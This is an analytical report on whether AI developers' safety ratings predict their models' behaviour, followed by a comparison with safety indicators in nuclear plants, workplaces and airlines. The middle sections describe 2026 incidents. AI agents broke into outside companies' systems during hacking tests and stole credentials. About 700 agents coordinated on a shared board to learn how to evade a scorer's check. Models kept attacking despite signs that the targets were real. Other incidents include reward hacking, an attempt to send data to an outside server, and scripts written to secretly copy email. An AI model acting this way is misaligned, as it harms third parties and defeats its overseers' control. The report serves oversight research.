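Differences between companies were much larger. After adjusting for capability, the company that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail ranking and more than half in the jailbreak ranking (effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57). This is the best evidence that something about a company other than its models' capability affects how they behave. The evidence is still limited, because each company contributed only a few models, so some difference would appear by chance, and the audit includes no significance test. The exams also don't measure how well a model works as an agent. The relevant difference between companies could be their safety practices, their choice of training data or how much they spend on people who rate answers.

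A rich company can pay for safety teams, outside testers and policy staff, all of which improve its grade, and also for the training that makes a model polite and careful. Money may be necessary for a well-behaved model, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Google and Meta have far more money than Anthropic, yet Google's models hacked their tests more than any others in the tracker's published figures. Meta's best model in Petrova and Burden's study, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 57.4% of scenarios against 65.9% for DeepSeek's, though it was older than most of its rivals.

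The comparison is also partly circular. The Index's Current Harms domain includes safety benchmarks, so the Index would correlate somewhat with other benchmarks even if its remaining indicators were worthless. Multiplying each company's overall score by six and subtracting its Current Harms grade removes the domain, though rounding means the result is a range for each company. The top four stay in the same order, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI end up roughly level, and DeepSeek and Mistral remain at the bottom. The correlation with reward hacking stays at 0.6, and the correlation of 0.79 with Petrova and Burden's results stays near 0.8, so circularity explains very little of the link, at least for these two tests.

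Training to the test is harder to rule out. A developer who knows how a benchmark works can train a model to do well on it without making the model better behaved in general, and a company that wants good grades has an incentive to do so. In a crude example from the audit, a program that calls every record unsafe without reading any would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer could accidentally get much the same effect by training a model to be suspicious.

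Small changes outside the model can also affect how it behaves in tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, telling an agent not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. A company could add that instruction to its system prompt and quickly improve its results. This isn't exactly dishonest, since users would benefit too, but testing with the instruction in place gives less evidence of what the training achieved.

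A milder form of the same problem is that a developer's models may do better on tests made with its tools. Petrova and Burden took some of their scenarios from explorations with Petri, Anthropic's tool, and Anthropic's models ranked first. But Anthropic's models also did far better than Google's or xAI's on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, which Anthropic didn't design, so familiarity with the test can't be the main reason for their good results. New tests are the best protection, but they don't stay new for long. Petrova and Burden have published their scenarios and Gray Swan is releasing its 12 new benchmarks, so the first results on each are probably the most informative.

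### Would a grade improve the forecast?

A company's previous model is usually available for anyone to test, and the results can help predict how its next model will behave. The company's safety grade is useful to a forecaster only if it improves on predictions made from those tests.

Petrova and Burden's results allow a rough check for the four companies with an older and a newer large model in the study.

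| Company | Older model | Pass rate | Newer model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 64.0% | GPT-5.2 | 87.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 54.9% | Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4% |

Developers rank in the same order on their newer models as on their older ones. Every edition of the Index since summer 2025 also puts them in that order, so its grades added no information beyond the older models' results. Neither the older results nor the grades would have predicted that OpenAI would improve by 23 points and Meta by less than 3.

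Meta now offers a way to test whether grades predict anything that a company's previous models don't, because its grade and its previous models point in different directions. Its models did badly in Petrova and Burden's study, but it rose to fourth place in the Index after publishing a fuller framework and running more tests. If its next models behave clearly better than DeepSeek's and xAI's on tests that Meta hasn't seen, the higher grade will have predicted an improvement that its old models didn't; otherwise, it will have reflected only better documentation.

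## Did the ratings foresee the break-ins of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These were real incidents rather than test results. The four companies have the four highest scores in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. If higher scores went with fewer incidents, we would expect more break-ins from lower-rated companies' agents. But this comparison covers only the break-ins that somebody found and made public, and highly rated companies may be better at finding and reporting them.

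### OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. According to Gold's *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents behind the attack were its own.

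According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability but had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

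METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked a real company largely to learn how to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

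Other incidents came out more slowly. In June an OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the prime minister announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. This account is second-hand, from Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, which relays the magazine Science Focus. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that the company had not disclosed the hijacking.

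OpenAI then set up a framework for disclosing incidents. Its first reports covered six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four others, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

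### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

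Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

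Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty test environment. Biased reasoning and recklessness are faults in the models, so the incidents count as alignment outcomes.

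The same assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies in May, and Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models in August.

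### What the raters could have known

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer 2026 Index on 3 June. All but the last of these events had happened by then.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | September |
| The earliest Claude incident in the July report | April | 30 July |
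| Gemini gets into three companies' systems | May | September |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |

No rater knew about any of this. Anthropic didn't know about its own two incidents either, so an honest answer to the Institute's survey would not have revealed them. In February, a month after the break-in but before finding it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as very low. It raised the rating to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

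OpenAI had more warning. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. The company says that in early July the managers responsible for incidents still didn't recognise how significant this was.

In its Index, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment, and ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment for the breadth of its testing. Lower grades in these areas, where the weaknesses were, could have predicted the break-ins. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real.

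The low grades for Existential Safety were more useful. That domain covers how companies monitor the models they use internally, and reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff began using a model widely. These were accurate warnings about the industry as a whole, but the ranking did not correctly predict which companies would have incidents.

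The ranking also had little time to be right before the models changed. METR reported in November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By then the company had finished training three unreleased models since the beginning of July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (METR's investigation of the break-ins is separate.)

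### One chance in 126

Each of the four companies with a disclosed break-in has a higher score than all five companies without one. If break-ins happened to companies at random, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine.

The calculation is based on the assumption that the other five companies had nothing to disclose. None of them seems to have reported a break-in by its own agents by December 2026, but outsiders found two less serious incidents.

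One involved Alibaba, which ranks sixth. Cohere, a Canadian competitor, said that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which could mean up to 100 attempts a week for a service handling 10 million actions a week. Several researchers thought the model had probably learned this behavior in training, and some suspected that Cohere had steered it. Cohere published its records so that others could check.

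The other involved xAI, now called SpaceXSI, which ranks seventh. The security firm Claroc found that the company's coding agent, Grok Build, had put users' apps at web addresses that strangers could discover. Some of the exposed material belonged to SpaceXSI. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, the company didn't respond until Claroc tagged Elon Musk on X. The data leaked because of a design flaw, not because an agent had broken into anything.

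Neither case is comparable to the attack on Hugging Face, but we can include both and recalculate the odds. The last column gives the chance that companies picked at random would rank at least as high.

| Companies counted | Number | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 2 | 1 in 36 |
| The four with disclosed break-ins | 4 | 1 in 126 |
| Those four and Alibaba | 5 | 1 in 63 |
| Those four, Alibaba and xAI | 6 | 1 in 21 |

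The evidence is somewhat weaker than all these figures suggest, because people noticed the pattern before they calculated its odds. Still, chance alone is not a convincing explanation. Something about highly rated companies makes a publicly known break-in more likely.

### Capability and exposure

An agent has to be fairly capable to break into a system, and the companies at the top of the Index make the most capable models. OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown software flaws, which most models could not do. But Claude used only basic techniques in the three incidents disclosed in July. It needed persistence more than skill, with runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Some models from lower-rated companies might manage that.

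More capability doesn't always mean more misbehaviour, either. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. (They may have realised that the simulation was a simulation, so they could behave differently in a real case.)

A company's exposure to incidents depends on how often it puts agents in a position to do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and all four Claude incidents happened in hacking tests, with some safeguards switched off. The Index rewards companies for running such tests and for drawing out a model's full ability. More testing can therefore raise both a company's grade and its chance of an incident, so the amount of testing is a confounder.

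Anthropic's figures show how strong this effect could be. The three incidents it found in July came from 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If another company's models misbehaved at the same rate but it ran only 1,000 such tests, it would have about a 4% chance of seeing any incident. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs came from one faulty exercise.

Companies that do less safety testing aren't necessarily less exposed, though. OpenAI's first trouble came in May during ordinary training, when an agent couldn't open some files it needed and tried to get onto the internet. Any developer that trains agents gives them many tasks like this, and some will be broken.

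### Who looks and who tells

Disclosure probably explains more of the pattern than testing does. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, when its earliest known incident was about six months old. By the time it published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the January incident only because, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set its first search had missed. If Anthropic had never looked, its record might appear clean today.

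Victims are therefore unlikely to expose a developer that doesn't search its own logs. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack without help. But those agents were numerous and conspicuous, whereas a single agent that guesses a weak password and copies a database looks much like an ordinary criminal.

The number of incidents also depends on what a company counts. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had acknowledged in an internal investigation at least 80 cases in which its agents acted outside their limits, according to Volny.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the state's account. Two days later, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.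 Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says OpenAI suspected that training the model to resist prompt injection had caused this behaviour.

A company that reports near misses like this one will have a longer list of incidents than one that reports only successful break-ins, even if its models behave better.

All four companies with disclosed break-ins had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and only one other company, Z.ai, had. If answering were unrelated to disclosing break-ins, all four would be among the five respondents about 4% of the time. Companies that answer a rater's questions may also be more willing to admit to a break-in. The grades could then predict disclosure quite well but be a poor guide to how many break-ins happen.

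One piece of evidence didn't depend on a company to find and report it. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this time a mistaken connection couldn't explain the model's behaviour.

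The test confirms that the best-rated company's model could misbehave in this way, but the Institute would have to give the same test to models from all nine companies to show whether those from lower-rated companies would do better or worse. Outsiders can run open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek without permission, but only Anthropic could switch off the safeguards on Mythos 5. So even government tests may find more problems at companies that cooperate.

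Gray Swan's tests give some reason to doubt that the lower-rated companies' models are safer. xAI's Grok hacked its rewards far more often in these tests than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. A model that readily breaks a test's stated rules is unlikely to avoid incidents in real use.

### How the companies responded

How a developer responds to an incident is also an outcome, and perhaps a more useful one for judging how it would handle a dangerous system. Responding involves finding the problem, telling others and stopping the activity that caused it.

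OpenAI had several chances to find the problem earlier. Its team noticed the message board in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but those on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff took an internal software server offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response. If it had stopped the tests on 27 June until it understood the problem, it might have prevented the attack two weeks later.

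OpenAI acted much faster after 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

Anthropic was slow to start looking for incidents but acted quickly once its review began. It halted its hacking tests that day and found the three incidents the next. On 27 July it notified the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its report. In a letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that it hadn't released the logs or said whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July (Casar, 2026). He also saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later published the Mythos 5 transcript and its reassessment, and gave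 METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Nolan (2026) reports that both companies also paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Anthropic's pause covered the riskier environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error, and some of these were still out of use at the end of August. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. In September, after another agent had got past network controls during training, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

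Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. This is some of the best public evidence on r, the chance that a developer deploys a system after its tests have found a fault. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, so this one decision is weak evidence of what it would do without that scrutiny. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

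The ratings would not have helped anyone predict these pauses. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause, and AI companies called for a pause only if competitors stopped too. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work without waiting for competitors. But the pauses lasted only weeks and followed public embarrassment, and neither company halted all its development. A year-long pause that let a competitor take the lead would be a much harder test of their willingness to stop.

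Outsiders could not see some of Anthropic's earlier decisions to stop work. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to hack its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, months before it knew of any break-in. These decisions suggest that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but it still overlooked the test environments where the break-ins happened.

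### Better indicators

Judging from the companies' own accounts, several facts would have been useful to know before July. None of them is among the 37 indicators the Index lists, though its indicator on internal monitoring comes close.

| Possible indicator | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Share of tests that somebody or something monitors live | Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |
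| Number of independent barriers around a test | Anthropic had largely relied on one |
| Share of training environments that are broken or easy to cheat in | Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments during the April freeze |
| What staff do after an alert | OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June |

The last of these may be the most important. At both companies, automated systems flagged problems and people dismissed the warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed alerts about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such environments contributed to the incidents. A rater who counts monitoring tools would give both companies full credit, but examining a sample of dismissed alerts might have revealed the problem.

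The same Risk Report in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating also describes a gap in its filters against biological weapons. The company introduced the filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on its contractors' chats with its models, 133 million chats in all. Ratings that credited the company for having the filters could not have revealed this gap.

Outsiders can't collect these facts from published documents, but embedded evaluators could if their agreements let them examine alerts and logs. They would also need some freedom to publish bad news. METR acknowledges that while editing its report on OpenAI, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

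Indicators are easy to fit to an accident once its cause is known. These four would have to predict later incidents before anyone could trust them, and the next failure may involve something they don't measure. Organisations in older industries have had disasters while scoring well on the things they had learned to measure.

Raters also have to decide how to treat companies that reported break-ins. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's 80 alleged incidents as evidence of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out for risks that the whole industry faces. If the next edition of the Index lowers a company's grade for each break-in it reports, companies will have a reason to stop searching their logs. The Index's new indicator on serious incidents already covers how a company responds, so reviewers could give more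 weight to how quickly the company found the problem, told the victims and stopped the work that caused it.

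## When have safety indicators predicted accidents in other industries?

Safety indicators have a better record in older industries than in AI. Researchers have studied hundreds of workplaces and found that those with better safety scores usually had somewhat fewer injuries and equipment problems. This evidence covers frequent, limited harms, and the closest equivalents in AI are everyday model misbehaviour and smaller incidents.

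Accident investigations can't show whether safety indicators predict accidents, because investigators who already know that a plant has failed will look for weaknesses in its culture, and most organisations have some. According to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture in Japan was an important contributing factor. That may well be true, but a test of prediction has to measure every plant in advance, including those that go on to have no accidents.

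### Safety culture at American nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether safety culture, the beliefs and values about safety that people in an organisation share, was related to performance at US nuclear sites. They used a survey from the summer of 2010, in which 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of the country's total, rated 110 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", from 1 to 7. They averaged each site's answers to 60 of the statements and compared the averages with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

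The 11 measures count lesser problems that might lead to a nuclear accident, because accidents themselves are far too rare. The table gives the correlations for eight of the measures. A negative number means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Problem | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
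| Staff complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The survey correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among these 22 tests, so there is clearly some link. But the individual correlations are imprecise. With 63 sites, a measured correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49.

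Some of the correlations lasted less than a year. Answers to the survey's questions about training had a correlation of −0.46 with emergency shutdowns in 2010, the strongest for any part of the survey, but only −0.09 with shutdowns in 2011. Someone who had seen only the 2010 figures might have recommended training quality as a leading indicator of shutdowns, and it would have failed to predict them the following year.

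Morrow and colleagues also tried to predict each measure from the survey's nine parts together. The nine parts accounted for 48% of the variation in staff complaints in 2011, but nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15% of the variation among 63 sites. After a standard adjustment for this, the figure is 39% for complaints, 15% for chemical impurities and at most 11% for any other measure.

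The 2011 results are also weaker evidence that the survey can forecast safety than they appear. A badly run plant probably has unhappy staff, a poor record this year and a poor record next year. The researchers compared the 2011 results with the survey scores without accounting for the 2010 results, so the study can't show whether the survey improves on a forecast made from the plant's past record. The same doubt applies to the AI Safety Index, which ranked four companies in the same order as tests of their older models already had.

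The injury rate was the only measure that had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. This counts against relying on a single measure of safety, because the injury rate is one of the most common ways to judge a plant's safety. Morrow and colleagues suggest that injury rates have less to do with an organisation's safety culture than the other measures do. A rating of AI developers could likewise predict how often their models lie but not how often their agents break into computers.

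The survey's questions about personal responsibility for safety were its least useful. Nearly everyone agreed, with an average answer of 6.54 out of 7, so there was little variation to compare with other measures. Ratings of AI developers on alignment also vary little, because nearly every company gets a very low score.

Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry funds. INPO owns the survey data.

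### Ratings that affect insurance

American nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, it sends each plant a large team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team spends about two weeks observing control room and maintenance work, interviewing staff and reading internal records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

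INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but its ratings matter to the companies' chief executives, who learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. They care about one another's results because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, and US law would require every reactor owner to help pay for the damage.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and is owned by the companies it insures, also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company can therefore pay more for a poor rating before anything has gone wrong. This suggests that the insurer thinks the ratings predict claims, though its owners may simply want to put pressure on weak plants.

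INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how well they predict accidents, but staff may speak more openly to inspectors as a result. With public ratings of AI developers, anyone can check the grades, but the raters see very little of what happens inside the companies.

### Do good attitudes prevent injuries?

Much more research exists on ordinary workplaces, most of it about safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety counts where they work. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many such studies. Across 13 samples covering 421 work groups, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.34, or −0.39 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected correlation between individual workers' views of how much safety counts and their own accidents was only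 −0.14.

It makes sense that groups are easier to predict than individuals, because an average of many opinions is more reliable than one and a group has more accidents to count. The link was also stronger when studies used official or medical records (−0.42 for groups) than when they asked people to remember their accidents (−0.21, from only two samples). So the link can't be due only to some people answering every question negatively.

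Safety climate predicted safe behaviour better than it predicted injuries. Its corrected correlation with safe behaviour was 0.51 for groups and 0.49 for individuals. The gap was wider for safety knowledge, which had a correlation of 0.61 with safe behaviour but no significant link to accidents, although only three samples covered accidents. Whether a careless act injures anyone depends partly on luck, so any indicator of carelessness will predict injuries less well than it predicts careless acts. Disasters usually depend on an even longer chain of events than injuries do.

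Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured climate and accidents at about the same time. The correlation could therefore arise because injuries make people think less of their employer's safety, rather than because a poor climate causes injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether the injuries came before or after the climate measurement.

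| What researchers compared | Samples | Groups | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate with later injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries with climate | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |

Injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. They conclude that each influences the other, which is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The same old machines could explain injuries last year, worried staff today and more injuries next year.

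The relevant figure for a forecaster is −0.24, which is much weaker than the −0.39 from the studies that ignored timing. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.65 and +0.18 in most settings, so climate may be useless as a warning in some workplaces. The forecasts were weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and the average period was only about nine months.

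The more committed employees thought their managers were to safety, the fewer injuries followed (a correlation of −0.30). This was the best predictor among the parts of safety climate, and the only one that seemed reliable across different settings. Employees' ratings of safety procedures had a correlation of +0.19 with injuries, which would mean that groups with better-rated procedures had more injuries, but that result comes from just four samples with 96 groups and may be chance. It still doesn't support the idea that good procedures alone are a sign of safety, and procedures are what raters of AI developers can see most easily.

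Injury counts, like counts of AI break-ins, are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or losing a bonus. If workers report injuries more honestly where the safety climate is good, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the studies found.

Improving a useful indicator doesn't always do much to prevent accidents. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found more modest effects from programmes to improve safety climate, at least in the short term, than from engineering controls, especially those that work without anyone having to decide to use them. A blade guard, for example, protects workers even when they are careless. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be a test computer with no physical connection to the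 internet, which would have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins whatever the staff or the models believed.

### What a correlation is worth

It's hard to tell from a correlation how much a safety score would help in practice. Suppose 100 firms of equal size average two injuries each, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much the firms differ) of two injuries. If safety scores follow a bell curve, the better-scoring half of the firms will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean score.

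The uncorrected correlation between climate and later injuries in Beus and colleagues' data was −0.22. That is the right figure here because anyone using a real survey has to work with its errors. Firms in the better half would then average 0.22 × 0.8 × 2, or about 0.35, fewer injuries than the overall mean. They would have 1.65 injuries each and 82 in total, leaving 118 for the other half.

The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that, of two firms picked at random, the one with the better score has fewer injuries.

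| Correlation | Injuries in better-scored half | Injuries in worse-scored half | Better-scored firm has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| −0.22 (climate and later injuries) | 82 | 118 | 57% |
| −0.34 (all group studies) | 73 | 127 | 61% |
| −0.70 (for comparison) | 44 | 156 | 75% |

An insurer with thousands of customers could make good use of the second row, since its worse-scored customers would have over 40% more injuries than the others. For someone choosing between two firms, the score is only a little better than tossing a coin. People who read ratings of AI developers usually want to know whether one named company is safer than another, and a correlation of the size found in workplaces would give them the wrong answer about four times in ten.

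### Certified workplaces

Certificates resemble the AI ratings more closely than staff surveys do, because they reward an organisation for having certain processes. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. A company could get a certificate by setting up the required processes, without having to reach any particular injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared American workplaces certified to a safety management standard with others, using certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data. The certifiers supplied just over 1,300 US certifications, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, an interview with the chair of the international committee responsible for such standards.

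The workplaces that sought certificates were already safer than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, reports in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* that in an earlier version of the research, each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of getting certified within two years. If the researchers had only compared workplaces with and without certificates, they would have also attributed this existing difference to the certificates.

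They therefore matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, and used difference-in-differences, as Hausman did for nuclear plants. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. Cases serious enough for the worker to need a different job or restricted duties fell by 24%. Some of the reduction may not be due to the certificate, since a new manager who cared about safety could have both applied for it and reduced injuries by other means.

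An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose comparable workplaces average 10 cases a year, and those about to seek a certificate average 8. If certification then prevents 20% of those 8 cases, certified workplaces will average 6.4. A customer choosing a certified supplier can expect 36% fewer cases there, whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification should expect a reduction of at most 20%, and perhaps less, since reluctant companies may do the minimum. Customers also couldn't use the certificate to identify safer companies once every company had one.

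The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. When few developers published one, a framework may have been a sign of a careful company. Now that laws in California and New York require large developers to have one, it is a much weaker sign, even if the laws make every developer somewhat safer.

Certification may help more where accidents are harder to prevent. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 US-listed manufacturers and found that their safety improved significantly after certification. The gains were larger in companies with more complex operations and in those with closely linked processes, where a fault in one step quickly affects the next. This is encouraging for AI development, which has both features. But certifiers normally inspect a workplace before certifying it, while most ratings of AI developers rely on documents.

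### Airlines on a safety register

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs a similar scheme called the IATA Operational Safety Audit. Auditors check how an airline manages its flights, maintenance, training and other operations. Airlines that pass join a public register and must renew their registration periodically. IATA requires all its members to be on the register.

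IATA also publishes the accident rates, which have generally been lower for airlines on the register than for those off it. IATA has an interest in showing that the audit it promotes works, though aircraft accidents are hard to hide.

The larger difficulty is that the two groups of airlines differ in many other ways. Those off the register include many small carriers, some of which fly older aircraft to airports with poor equipment and weak government oversight. Many also have less money, and Rose's study of American airlines linked low profits to more accidents at smaller carriers. IATA's comparison is still a reasonable guide for passengers choosing an airline. To measure the audit's own effect, researchers would have to follow the same airlines before and after they joined the register, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with workplaces.

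IATA's figures have an advantage over any count of AI incidents because they give accidents per million flights, which keeps a large airline from looking dangerous merely because it flies more. No AI developer regularly publishes how many hours its agents work or how many hacking tests it runs, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate. Anthropic's report of 6 harmful runs out of 141,006 is a rare exception.

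### Which of these conditions AI development meets

The successful tests had many comparable sites, outcomes that happened often, people with access to the sites, and technology that changed slowly. AI development only partly meets these conditions.

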